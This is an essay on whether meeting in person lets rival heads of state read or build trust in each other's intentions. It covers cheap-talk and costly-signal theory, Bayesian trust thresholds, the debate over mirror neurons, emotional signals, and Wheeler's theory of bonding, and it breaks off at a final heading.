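# Face-to-face diplomacy and personal trust between rival leaders

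## What do leaders claim to learn by meeting, and why do many theorists doubt it?

Face-to-face diplomacy is the conduct of relations between states through meetings in person. Its most visible form is the summit, a meeting between heads of state or government. Rival leaders use summits to settle disputes and sign what their officials have drafted, and many also use them to judge the other leader. After his first meeting with Adolf Hitler, in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". In June 2001, President George W. Bush told reporters after his first meeting with Vladimir Putin that he had looked the man in the eye and got "a sense of his soul".

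Many scholars of international politics distrust such reports on principle, regardless of how those two judgements turned out. In *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes (2013) wrote that diplomats and leaders have argued for years that there is often no substitute for meeting a counterpart, while theorists have largely dismissed the meetings because a leader with something to hide would conceal it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. How much their leaders' personal relations can add to such an agreement depends on whether the diplomats or the theorists are right.

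### The problem of intentions

A leader hopes to learn at a summit what the rival wants and will do. This is hard to know because the rival may gain by lying, a difficulty called the problem of intentions. The problem matters more because governments must decide whether to arm or disarm, and whether to sign an agreement, before they know.

Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so two peaceful states can come to fear each other. Scholars call this the security dilemma. The British International Studies Association illustrates it with two strangers. If one picks up a stick, the other cannot tell whether it is for protection or attack and may pick up a bigger one, which the first stranger then has to interpret in turn.

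Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rival governments so often fail to avoid war by talking. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and rational governments should be able to find it. Fearon gave two main reasons why they may not. First, a government may be unable to commit itself to keeping a bargain once breaking it becomes attractive. Second, each side's leaders have private information about their own forces and their willingness to fight.

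Leaders who want to avoid a war have good reason to share what they know, so private information alone would not be enough to cause one. But they also want a favourable deal, and lying can get them one. A government that would give up a disputed province gains by insisting that it would fight for it, while one planning a surprise attack gains by hiding its strength.

Fearon used a simple bargaining model to show how this affects conversation. One state decides how much to take, and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war. Beforehand, the second state can announce what it would fight for, with no penalty for bluffing. Theorists call this cheap talk, a statement that is no harder to make when it is false. If the first state took less whenever it heard a firm announcement, every defender would make one, and the first state could not tell which were bluffing. It therefore does best to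 take the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

Fearon's example is July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor was concealing how strongly he backed Austria, so he avoided asking the British directly what they would do. The British foreign secretary may not have grasped until 29 July that the Germans needed a stronger warning, and by then backing down had become harder for everyone.

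This argument applies to any channel, including a face-to-face meeting. Leaders who are bluffing have reason to use the same words as leaders giving an honest warning, and the same expression and tone of voice if they can produce them. Much of the later dispute about summits is over whether bluffers can fake expression and tone.

On this view, a costly signal can change minds because it is an act that an insincere party would be much less willing to take than a sincere one. Fearon mentions building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign land, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved false. He also points out that these signals can be dangerous, since the surest way for a government to show that it is willing to fight is to do something that makes a fight more likely.

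### Why the sceptics think intentions stay hidden

Fearon's argument concerns leaders who exaggerate their toughness, but at a summit between rivals, a leader who exaggerates good will is more worrying. The best-known sceptic here is John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. In *The Gathering Storm*, a lecture on the rise of China, Mearsheimer (2010) argues that outsiders can see and count missiles, but nobody can verify intentions because they exist in the minds of decision makers. Leaders can describe their intentions, but "talk is cheap", and leaders have lied to foreigners before.

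Mearsheimer does not think that a state's conduct reveals its intentions either. A state might try to prove itself peaceful by buying only defensive weapons, but negotiators at the 1932 Disarmament Conference could not agree on whether a tank or an aircraft carrier was offensive or defensive. Past good behaviour may only reflect past weakness. Even someone who knew a state's current intentions perfectly could not be sure of its future ones, because nobody can say who will be running its foreign policy in five or ten years.

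Sebastian Rosato, of the University of Notre Dame, takes the argument further in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief for the journal International Security. Even in a democracy, he argues, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they want to keep those plans secret. An aggressor may also act friendly to lull its victim, and a peaceful state may act aggressive to deter attackers, so friendly or hostile behavior is weak evidence of a state's intentions. In a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato applied this argument even to pairs of powers that historians have credited with mutual trust, including the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War, and found that they were still acutely uncertain about each other.

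Other specialists disagree. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), published in the same journal. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, argues that Mearsheimer's assumption of uncertain intentions is either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions, depending on how one reads it. This criticism has some merit. Mearsheimer tends to argue that states can never be certain of one another, which is surely right, but people act without certainty all the time. A government can have many degrees of confidence between certainty and total ignorance, and it needs to know how much is enough to make cooperation sensible. Interviewed for *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer accepted that adversaries can cooperate and even become friends, and said that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions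 would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

### How much trust is enough?

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd uses game-theoretic models in which neither side knows whether the other wants only security or wants to expand. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and argues that cooperation requires a minimum level of trust. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) quote his view that trust and mistrust "can make the difference between peace and war".

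A small model in the same spirit shows how. Two governments each decide whether to cooperate, say by limiting a weapon, or to refuse. A government that prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage is sincere, and its payoffs look like this:

| | The rival cooperates | The rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Refuse** | 3 | 2 |

A sincere government does best when both sides cooperate and worst when it is the only one that cooperates. An insincere government prefers refusing while the other side cooperates to mutual cooperation. It does better by refusing whatever the other side does, so it never cooperates.

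Let *p* be the probability a government assigns to its rival being sincere, and assume for the moment that a sincere rival will cooperate. Cooperating brings 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. Refusing brings 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is at least as good as refusing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. This minimum probability is the trust threshold.

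A government that puts the chance at 0.30 will refuse, because cooperating yields 1.2 on average and refusing yields 2.3. If the rival is sincere but equally distrustful, both refuse and each gets 2, though each could have had 4. Yoder and Haynes define the security dilemma this way, as conflict caused by misplaced distrust between states with benign intentions.

The threshold of 2/3 is, if anything, too low, because a sincere rival may hold back out of its own fears. If sincere rivals cooperate only four times in five, the threshold rises to 5/6. It also rises when a mistake would do more harm. If the payoff for being exploited is −10 instead of 0, a government needs to be about 92% sure. Mearsheimer's position looks stronger when put this way than when he states it as a demand for certainty. If a mistake could destroy a state, the threshold may be too high for any ordinary evidence to meet.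 It may be quite low for a limited agreement, from which a state could recover if the rival cheated.

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A government asks how likely the evidence would be if the rival were sincere and how likely if it were not, and shifts its belief accordingly. Imagine a thousand rivals, of whom 300 are sincere, which matches a belief of 0.30. Suppose 80% of sincere rivals would take a certain risky step, such as pulling troops back from a border, but only 16% of insincere ones would. Then 240 sincere rivals and 112 insincere ones take the step. A government that sees a rival take it is looking at one of these 352, of whom 240 are sincere, so its belief rises from 0.30 to 0.68 and crosses the threshold.

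Suppose instead that the rival says, with feeling, that it wants peace. All 300 sincere rivals would say this, and so would all 700 insincere ones. Hearing it therefore leaves the probability that the rival is sincere at 0.30. Insincere rivals would say it because they gain as much from being believed as sincere ones do. Either kind gets a payoff of 4 if it wins the other side's cooperation and 2 if it does not.

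The same payoffs show that an act signals sincerity only if it hurts an insincere state more than a sincere one. An act that hurt both equally would attract both or neither. A pullback meets this condition when it gives up the position from which an attack would start. If the loss is 1 for a state with no plans to attack and 3 for a state that has them, the sincere state still comes out ahead by winning the other's trust, while the insincere one ends up worse off. In practice, losses vary and some deceivers accept them to hide their plans, which explains the 16%.

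The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages, here five to one. Raising the probability that a rival is sincere from 0.30 to 2/3 takes evidence nearly five times as likely from a sincere rival as from an insincere one, which is a lot to expect from a single clue. Several weaker clues can do this together, a possibility that Rosato considers and rejects in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his book. Two clues that are each a little over twice as likely from a sincere rival would be enough, but only if they are independent, and a rival who is staging a deception will stage them together.

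The percentages are also subjective estimates. When President Anwar Sadat of Egypt flew to Israel in 1977, his foreign minister resigned and the Arab League expelled his country. Yet Holmes recalls in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book on diplomacy, that Israeli defence officials suspected a trick and Prime Minister Menachem Begin remained unconvinced that Sadat wanted peace. The visit is not evidence of sincerity to someone who thinks an insincere leader would accept those consequences too.

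A sincere leader may also lose office or change his mind before an agreement has run its course, and meeting him gives the government no information about his successor. If there is one chance in ten of such a change, and the leadership that follows it is insincere, a belief of 0.68 that the leader is sincere now becomes a probability of only 0.61 that sincerity will last for the whole agreement. That puts the government back below the threshold.

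### When private talk does inform

The claim that words teach nothing holds only under certain conditions, and the theorists who rely on it have said so. Fearon noted that talk can matter when the two sides are not wholly opposed, or when they deal with each other often enough for a reputation to be worth having.

The first exception is when both sides want the same outcome. Two captains on a collision course both want to miss each other, so when one announces a turn to starboard, the other believes it, because neither gains anything from a lie. Rivals share such interests more often than their speeches suggest, for instance in not starting a war by accident. At the other extreme, Trager acknowledges in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2011) that threats that a leader loses nothing by making sometimes cannot affect the other side's beliefs at all.

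In *The Might of the Pen*, Anne Sartori (2002) developed the point about reputation by modelling diplomacy as cheap talk in a series of disputes with no fixed end. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to be believed in the near future, and so is less likely to get what it wants. This gives governments a reason to admit that some issues are not vital to them, which makes them more credible when they say that others are. The mechanism doesn't require a public audience, but it works only if leaders value their future credibility more than what they could gain by lying. A leader who expects to win everything with one deception has little reason to protect a reputation for honesty, and this is the kind of leader a rival most needs to detect.

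Among rationalist theorists, Robert Trager has gone furthest in arguing that private talk can be informative. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), he observed that a threatened state can do more than stand firm or back down. It can also arm, look for new allies or strike first. Because a private threat may provoke any of these responses, bluffing is risky, and that risk gives the threat some credibility. In *Diplomacy* (2017), Trager described further mechanisms, including one based on the size of a demand. In 1859 Austria privately rejected a compromise under which it and Piedmont-Sardinia would both have stood down their forces, and insisted that Piedmont move first. By giving up a compromise it might have obtained, Austria persuaded others that it was ready to fight for the larger demand.

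Trager tested these ideas on the British Foreign Office's confidential records from 1855 to July 1914, noting each conclusion that officials drew about other powers' intentions. About half of these conclusions came from diplomatic encounters, a much greater share than came from military factors such as weapons building. So the officials did not treat talk as worthless, though the count doesn't show whether their conclusions were correct. Sartori, reviewing the book for Maddux and colleagues, adds that Foreign Office staff might be more likely to write about information that reached them through diplomatic channels, and that they also wrote to impress superiors and win arguments.

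This work narrows the sceptics' claim without overturning it. In each of Trager's mechanisms, words are informative because saying them falsely would be risky, which is a less overt form of costly signalling. Most of the results also concern resolve, or whether a state will fight for what it demands, while a leader at a summit often wants to know whether a rival who promises restraint means it. Holmes, in the same set of reviews, points out that the intentions in Trager's cases mostly concern the following days, weeks or months, whereas a dispute over a nuclear programme can last for years.

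### Revealing intentions and creating trust

None of these mechanisms requires the two leaders to meet in person. They can make a large demand by letter or put a reputation at stake through an ambassador. Those who think meeting in person adds something further have two different things in mind, which are easy to confuse.

A meeting may reveal intentions that already exist. In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes (2018) draws on neuroscience to argue that people can read one another's intentions in person better than skeptical theorists allow. In the model, a leader's impression is a piece of evidence like any other. If sincere rivals made a good impression 80% of the time and insincere ones 16% of the time, a good impression from an hour of conversation would be as strong evidence of sincerity as the troop withdrawal. If accomplished liars make a good impression as often as honest people do,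 even a vivid impression is no evidence of sincerity.

The other reply is that a meeting can create trust. Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar of international relations, argues that leaders can form a bond that leads them to trust each other, and that without one even very costly signals may fail to convince. Some scholars go further, arguing that leaders may arrive with only a vague idea of what they intend and decide as they talk. The 0.30 would then describe a rival who could still become sincere, and changing what the rival wants would matter more than catching liars. Leaders could do this even if they were poor judges of sincerity. But if only one leader felt the bond, that leader would be easier to exploit than if the two had never met.

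## How could a meeting reveal what a rival intends?

Marcus Holmes, a political scientist at William & Mary, has the most detailed theory of how a meeting could reveal a rival's intentions. In a 2013 article, he argued that the human brain has structures and processes devoted to working out other people's intentions from the cues they give face to face.

### Simulating another person's mind

Philosophers have two main accounts of how people know what someone else is thinking. According to "theory-theory", they reason from general knowledge of how minds work. According to simulation theory, they use their own minds as a model and partly reproduce the other person's mental state in themselves. Holmes thinks that theorists of international politics have relied on theory-theory, which makes other minds seem inaccessible, and he builds on simulation theory instead.

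Suppose a president offers to pull troops back from a border, and the foreign leader leans forward and smiles. In Holmes's theory, seeing these movements triggers brain activity in the president similar to that which accompanies the president's own smile. Gallese, Eagle and Migone (2007) call this "embodied simulation" and describe it as automatic and unconscious. Because the president usually smiles like that when pleased, the simulation also produces a faint feeling of pleasure. The president then senses, before thinking it over, that the other leader welcomes the offer. In a review of Holmes's book, de Posch (2018) calls the result an intuition.

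This explains only how the president would read an honest leader, and a dishonest leader can also smile. Holmes argues that people cannot fully control their faces and voices. He draws on the psychologist Paul Ekman, who described "microexpressions", facial movements that last less than a fifth of a second and show an emotion the person is trying to hide. Ekman also held that a false expression is usually slightly lopsided and comes and goes less smoothly than a real one. A leader who planned to break the agreement might briefly show contempt, and the president might sense that something was wrong without being able to say what.

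Each leader can read the other in a meeting, which can be an advantage for an honest leader. In William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, Holmes gives the example of Ronald Reagan. In 1983 a realistic NATO exercise alarmed the Soviet Union, which readied its nuclear forces. Holmes argues that the episode persuaded Reagan to meet a Soviet leader in person, so that he could explain that the United States had no intention of attacking and let the other man judge his sincerity.

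### What Holmes claims about lies and changes of mind

Holmes says in the William & Mary interview that clues to intent can be quite accurate "under certain conditions", but he does not say that leaders can read minds reliably. Many of the conditions concern the observer. As de Posch summarises the book, people with high emotional intelligence interpret nonverbal cues better, while narcissists and psychopaths interpret them badly. Familiarity, gender, social norms and the strength of existing beliefs may matter as well.

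Simulation may also depend on belonging to the same social group, which is a problem for a theory about rivals. In a 2009 experiment that Holmes cites, Xu and colleagues scanned the brains of Chinese and white volunteers as they watched videos of a needle pricking people's faces. A brain region that responds to pain responded less when the face belonged to someone from the other group. If simulation is weaker between groups, it may be weakest in meetings between rival leaders, where they need it most.

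Holmes argues that the brain's mirroring system can help people detect deception, and that some people are much better at this than others. He counts Chamberlain's talks with Hitler as a partial success because he thinks Chamberlain privately sensed Hitler's ruthlessness before setting the intuition aside. The theory is hard to refute, because Holmes can credit the mirroring system when a leader judges a rival correctly and blame narcissism or prior beliefs when a leader gets it wrong. A fair test would have to identify the narcissistic leaders before the meeting.

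Holmes also distinguishes a rival's present intentions from future ones. Simulation applies to present intentions, since nobody can simulate a decision the other person has not yet made. Mearsheimer's objection about future intentions therefore still holds, however well leaders read each other. Frequent meetings would help a leader notice a change of mind, but only after it had happened.

### The dispute over mirror neurons

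Holmes's confidence in simulation rests largely on mirror neurons, which researchers at the University of Parma discovered in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s. In a 1996 paper, Vittorio Gallese and colleagues reported recording from 532 neurons in two monkeys, in a brain area active during hand and mouth movements. Of these, 92 fired both when the monkey performed an action, such as grasping food, and when it watched an experimenter do something similar.

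Later experiments tested more directly whether mirror neurons respond to intentions. In one, about half of the mirror neurons tested still fired when a hand reached for an object behind a screen, where the monkey could not see the grasp. In 2005 Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues compared picking something up to eat it with picking it up to put it in a container, two actions that start the same way. Most of the mirror neurons they tested responded differently to the two actions before the experimenter's hand had moved on to the mouth or the container. Fogassi's team took this as a sign that the neurons help the monkey understand why someone is acting. But the monkey could also have guessed the next step from whether a container was in view, without learning anything from the movement.

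Researchers can seldom record from single neurons in people, so most of the human evidence comes from brain scans, which average over huge numbers of cells. Marco Iacoboni and colleagues showed 23 people films of a hand grasping a cup. In some films the setting suggested that the person was about to drink, and in others that they were clearing up. A frontal area that many researchers believe contains mirror neurons was more active when the films showed the grasp with a setting than without one. In 2010 Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded from 1,177 cells in patients with epilepsy whose doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains. Some of the cells responded both when patients grasped something or made a facial expression and when they watched someone else do the same. This is good evidence that people have cells with mirroring properties, though it doesn't show what the cells are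 for.

The cognitive scientist Gregory Hickok questioned whether mirror neurons produce understanding in a 2009 paper, *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding in Monkeys and Humans*, and in a later book, *The Myth of Mirror Neurons*. He accepts that the cells exist, but people understand many actions they cannot perform, and some patients whose brain damage prevents them from making certain movements or sounds can still recognise them. Hickok suggests that the cells link the sight of an action to a movement because this helps an animal choose its own response.

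People with Moebius syndrome, a condition that paralyses the face from birth, offer a test closer to diplomacy. They cannot copy a smile or a frown, so they should have great difficulty recognising expressions if recognition requires copying. Kathleen Rives Bogart and David Matsumoto tested 37 people with the syndrome in 2010 and found that they recognised facial expressions about as well as other people did. Smaller studies have found some who struggle, so copying may help, but it does not seem to be essential.

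In 2022 Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed a decade of further research in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* They concluded that these brain areas help with simple processing of what someone is doing, such as telling one type of grip from another. They also found strong evidence that the areas help people imitate body movements. But they concluded that the areas do not contribute to higher-level interpretation, including inferring what the actor intends, which is the function Holmes's theory most depends on.

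Holmes knew that the science was in dispute. His 2013 article cites the introduction and closing comment to a 2011 debate among specialists that included Hickok and Heyes, but nothing by either of them. In the 2018 book he is more careful and discusses scepticism about mirror neurons and the limits of the mirroring system over several pages. Heyes and Catmur's review came out four years later. It is harder to dismiss than the earlier criticism because it draws on brain stimulation and studies of patients as well as scans.

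### What is left without the neuroscience

Part of Holmes's argument does not depend on mirror neurons. People learn things from faces and voices, whichever brain cells are responsible. If insincere leaders give themselves away and their counterparts notice, a meeting can reveal intentions even if Holmes is wrong about how. But he would lose a reason to expect leaders to read each other accurately. A dedicated brain system with direct access to other minds would be a good reason to believe leaders who say they can judge a rival. Without one, their accuracy has to be measured, and in experiments most people do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths.

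Even if the neuroscience were sound, the theory would have a further difficulty, because the intentions studied in the laboratory are mostly physical and immediate, such as wanting to drink from a cup. In a 2004 study that Holmes cites, Julie Grèzes and colleagues showed volunteers videos of people lifting a box and asked whether the lifter was trying to mislead them about its weight. The videos contained a physical cue, since people move slightly differently when they lift a light box than when they lift a heavy one. A leader who falsely promises to observe an arms treaty for ten years does not have to fake a physical action.

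A leader who plans to cheat might still enjoy the dinner and like his guest, without feeling false. By simulating his state of mind, the guest would correctly sense his warmth but might mistake it for a commitment. Holmes's theory is most plausible for intentions that come with a strong feeling during the meeting, such as alarm at a proposal or eagerness to settle. Recognizing these is useful in a negotiation, but it falls well short of showing whether a rival is sincere.

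### Emotions as messages

*Emotions and the Communication of Intentions in Face-to-face Diplomacy* (Wong, 2016) offers a theory of how emotions reveal intentions that does not rely on mirror neurons. It starts from appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they assess their situation. People tend to get angry when they hold someone else responsible for blocking what they want, and to feel fear when the outlook is unpleasant and uncertain and they doubt that they can cope. An observer can therefore infer the assessment from the emotion. A negotiator who is furious about one clause and relaxed about another has probably shown which of them matters more.

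Wong reports much experimental support. In a study by Pietroni and colleagues, people bargained over two issues without knowing that each side cared more about a different one. Anger over one issue and contentment over the other helped them discover this and strike a deal in which each side got what it valued most. Gerben Van Kleef and colleagues found that people concede more to an angry opponent, apparently because they take the anger to mean the opponent will not settle for less.

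These results show that people treat emotions as information, but that information can be false. In some of Van Kleef's experiments, the opponent was a computer program sending messages that the researchers had written in advance. Participants conceded to anger that nobody felt, and they did so without seeing a face, so the experiments are weak evidence that leaders need to meet.

Wong gives several replies to the objection that diplomats will fake their emotions. One is that people cannot suppress every sign of what they feel. He quotes the political scientist Phil Arena, who compares diplomats to poker players with "tells", small habits that give away a hand. If there is even a slight chance that a bluffer will accidentally reveal himself, a meeting provides some information.

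This is correct, but a slight chance does not help much. In the earlier example, 300 of the thousand rivals are sincere. If 10% of the insincere ones give themselves away in a meeting, and sincere ones never show the same sign, 70 rivals are exposed. A leader who sees nothing suspicious is facing one of the remaining 930, so the probability that the rival is sincere rises from 0.30 to about 0.32. To reach the trust threshold of 2/3, the leader would have to catch about 79% of insincere rivals and never suspect a sincere one. Tells are much better at exposing a liar than at confirming that someone is honest. Sincere leaders get nervous too, so even a suspicious sign may be misleading.

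Wong also replies that faking is risky because people punish it. In experiments by Côté and colleagues, people bargained with someone working for the researchers. When this person put on a show of anger, they found him untrustworthy and became more stubborn. When he used "deep acting", which means working oneself up into the feeling, they were more likely to give way. Wong describes the deep-acted anger as genuine, and in a sense it was, but the actor produced it on instruction. The result suggests that clumsy faking backfires but that a negotiator who can summon real anger at will runs little risk of being punished for it, which is a problem for anyone hoping to read a talented politician.

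Wong argues, more originally, that emotions can be informative even when people can control them, because diplomats have conventions about displaying them. Diplomats are supposed to stay calm, so an outburst from a usually calm diplomat carries more weight. In May 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, learned in Damascus that President Hafez Assad of Syria planned to go back on two important compromises. Baker had sat patiently through Assad's monologues at four previous meetings, but this time he slammed his portfolio shut and announced that he was leaving. He later recalled that Assad seemed defensive for the first time. The signal worked partly because Baker had not used it before. Much as in Sartori's argument about reputation, outbursts soon lose their effect if a leader has one at every meeting.

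Wong's other cases are harder to interpret. In September 1898, when British and French troops faced each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile, the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, told the British ambassador with great feeling that France would fight rather than accept an insult to its honour. The ambassador reported that Delcassé was definitely not bluffing. Wong treats this as a successful reading, yet France agreed to withdraw within about five weeks. The ambassador may have been right that Delcassé was sincere when he spoke, but that was a poor guide to what France would do.

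In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, gave the German ambassador a second, angrier warning a few days after the first, which had made little impression in Berlin. The ambassador left the meeting shaken and wrote in his diary that war with Russia seemed unavoidable unless Austria backed down. He was right, and Wong has a strong point here, because the ambassador understood something from the meeting that his superiors at home did not. This also suggests an advantage of summits over ordinary diplomacy, since leaders who meet do not have to rely on an ambassador's report of how the other side looked and sounded.

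The Cuban missile crisis is the case that bears most directly on whether to trust a rival's promise. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would secretly remove its missiles from Turkey. Their earlier meetings had sometimes turned into shouting matches. This time, Dobrynin reported, Kennedy was more upset than he had ever seen him, and no longer tried to pick fights but kept returning to the need for a quick agreement. Wong argues that the Soviet side would probably have found the pledge less convincing without this change in manner. But the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Nikita Khrushchev had told his colleagues he meant to withdraw from Cuba before Dobrynin's account reached them. Wong also notes that the Soviet accounts may have exaggerated Kennedy's anxiety to make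 the Americans look more eager to yield. He offers his cases only as a first check that the theory is plausible.

### Why leaders trust their impressions

Holmes and Wong both argue that impressions from a meeting can be accurate. Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012), in *The Personal Touch*, make the more modest claim that leaders rely on them. They argue that leaders judge a rival's sincerity to an important extent by personal impressions as well as by costly signals, whereas mainstream theory expects them to use only the signals. Their main cases are Chamberlain's judgements of Germany in the late 1930s and Reagan's of the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. Both leaders relied on their impressions, but Chamberlain's misled him, so the cases illustrate how little a leader's reliance on an impression has to do with its accuracy.

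Keren Yarhi-Milo later compared leaders with their own intelligence services. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. It draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Yarhi-Milo tested whether observers judged an adversary by its costly actions, as theories of signalling predict, or by its military capabilities. Her own explanation, which she calls selective attention, fitted the evidence better than either.

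On this account, intelligence services concentrate on weapons and forces because they have years of expertise in counting them. Leaders prefer vivid information, which is concrete, close at hand and emotionally engaging. An hour with a rival is vivid in this sense, unlike even an extremely reliable table of missile numbers. Yarhi-Milo cites the psychologists Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett, who suggested that people may give extra weight to what they have witnessed themselves. She told Debenedetti (2016), in the interview *Keren Yarhi-Milo*, that such encounters sometimes affect leaders more than intelligence reports do.

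Yarhi-Milo deliberately leaves aside whether the leaders were right. She points out that answering this would first require establishing what the Nazi and Soviet leaders really believed their own intentions to be. But her explanation weakens one argument that leaders can read a rival's intentions in person. Wong reasons that British and French officials would not have kept meeting during the Fashoda crisis unless they expected to learn something, and Holmes takes seriously practitioners' testimony that meetings are indispensable. If vivid experiences feel informative whether or not they are, leaders would call meetings indispensable even if their impressions were worthless.

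In the model of trust, giving a good impression too much weight could badly mislead a leader. Suppose a sincere rival is only 1.2 times as likely as an insincere one to make a good impression. The impression should then raise the leader's belief that the rival is sincere from 0.30 to about 0.34. A leader who gives it the same weight as the troop withdrawal, which was five times as likely from a sincere rival, will raise that belief to 0.68 and decide to cooperate.

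Yarhi-Milo expects that leaders who already see an adversary as hostile will dismiss even costly gestures of reassurance as tricks or as the result of economic trouble at home. A meeting might persuade such a leader where a troop withdrawal had failed, which would help if the rival were sincere. But it can also increase distrust. Hall and Yarhi-Milo cite the 1961 Vienna summit between John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev, where personal impressions led to a negative judgement of sincerity. A leader who puts too much weight on a bad meeting may turn away a rival who would have kept an agreement.

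## How could a meeting create trust that was not there before?

Nicholas Wheeler once thought that a leader could start building trust alone. In 2008 he and Ken Booth discussed a "leap in the dark", a dramatic gesture meant to convince an enemy of the leader's peaceful intentions. Wheeler (2018) later argued in *Trusting Enemies* that the two leaders first have to meet and form a bond.

### How enemies come to trust each other

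The process starts when a leader realises that the rival may be acting out of fear, and that the leader's own state may have caused that fear. Booth and Wheeler call this "security dilemma sensibility". A president who has it would respond to a rival's new missiles by asking whether their own country's recent exercises near the border had prompted them. Many leaders never consider their own state's role. The political scientist Ole Holsti described a "bad faith" way of thinking, in which people attribute an enemy's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to the pressure it is under.

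At this stage a leader only suspects that the rival is afraid, and Wheeler thinks meeting is the best way to test this suspicion. When they meet, each leader forms an impression of whether the other means well, keeps promises and has the power to carry them out. Wheeler calls this impression an "index of trustworthiness", borrowing "index" from Robert Jervis, who used it for behaviour that observers find convincing because they think it comes directly from a person's real intentions or abilities.

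If the impressions are good, the leaders may begin to bond. Each starts to treat the other's security as one of his own interests and to see him as a person, not only as the representative of a hostile state. This can take time. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, made no progress at two formal meetings and bonded at their third, a private lunch in September 1998.

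At the end of the process, the leaders stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Van de Wetering (2018), reviewing Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies*, contrasts this "bonded" trust with the "calculative" kind, in which a leader weighs the risks and expects to come to no harm. Leaders who have bonded know that betrayal is possible but leave it out of their decisions, a state Wheeler calls "suspension". Many relationships never reach it. George H. W. Bush left the 1989 Malta summit with a good opinion of Mikhail Gorbachev, but a few months later he was again wondering whether Gorbachev would keep his word not to use force in the Baltic republics.

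In the model of trust, bonding would change what a leader wants. Suppose an insincere leader gets 4 from exploiting the rival and 3 from mutual cooperation. After bonding, he cares enough about the rival to count the rival's payoff at a third of its value. Mutual cooperation gives a sincere rival 4, so it is now worth 3 plus 4/3 to the leader, or about 4.3. Exploiting the rival is still worth only 4, because the rival gets nothing. The leader now prefers cooperating to exploiting, which makes him sincere. Any weight above a quarter would have the same effect.

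In suspension, by contrast, a leader ignores the risk of betrayal and acts as though the rival were certain to be sincere. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Two sincere leaders who trusted each other this way could make agreements that would otherwise require more evidence than either could get. But a leader who trusted a liar this way would disregard every warning.

### Does trust come before signals or after them?

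In Kydd's model, costly signals produce trust. Wheeler's most contested claim is that trust usually comes first, and that leaders read signals of peaceful intent correctly because they already trust the sender. He argues that a signal is only as costly as the receiver believes it to be. His main example is Sadat's trip to Jerusalem, which left Begin unconvinced.

Janice Gross Stein, of the University of Toronto, disputes this example in *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book with a response by Wheeler. She points out that most of Israel's senior leaders did read Sadat correctly. The visit jolted them into considering a withdrawal from Sinai in return for peace, and hard bargaining then led to a treaty that had lasted decades when she wrote. Sadat and Begin disliked each other intensely throughout. Wheeler replies that Begin himself never read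 the visit correctly, and that the treaty needed President Jimmy Carter's mediation. Even if he is right on both counts, Egypt and Israel made peace without a bond between their leaders.

A weaker version of Wheeler's claim fits easily into Kydd's approach. Suppose a gesture is twice as likely from a sincere rival as from an insincere one. It would not raise a government's belief that its rival is sincere from 0.30 to the trust threshold, but it would be enough if a good meeting had already raised that belief to 0.50. So a gesture that would have failed before a meeting could succeed afterward, even though both leaders are still calculating. This assumes that the good meeting was itself evidence of sincerity.

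Yarhi-Milo, the other reviewer, noted that Wheeler's argument may be circular. Wheeler says that leaders need the index of trustworthiness before they can bond, but also that they must bond before they can interpret signals accurately. If leaders get the index by interpreting signals, bonding and accurate interpretation seem to require each other. Wheeler answers that he means two kinds of evidence. Leaders get the index from the other leader's words and manner in person, and the bond then helps them interpret acts of state, such as Sadat's visit.

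This answer removes the circularity, but it makes bonding depend on leaders' ability to judge from a rival's manner whether he is trustworthy. If they cannot, they will bond with untrustworthy rivals as readily as with trustworthy ones. Van de Wetering notes that Wheeler relies on research in psychology and neuroscience that he believes shows people are excellent judges of trustworthiness when they meet face to face. Wheeler's theory is therefore less independent of Holmes's than it first appears.

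### Why some leaders get on and others do not

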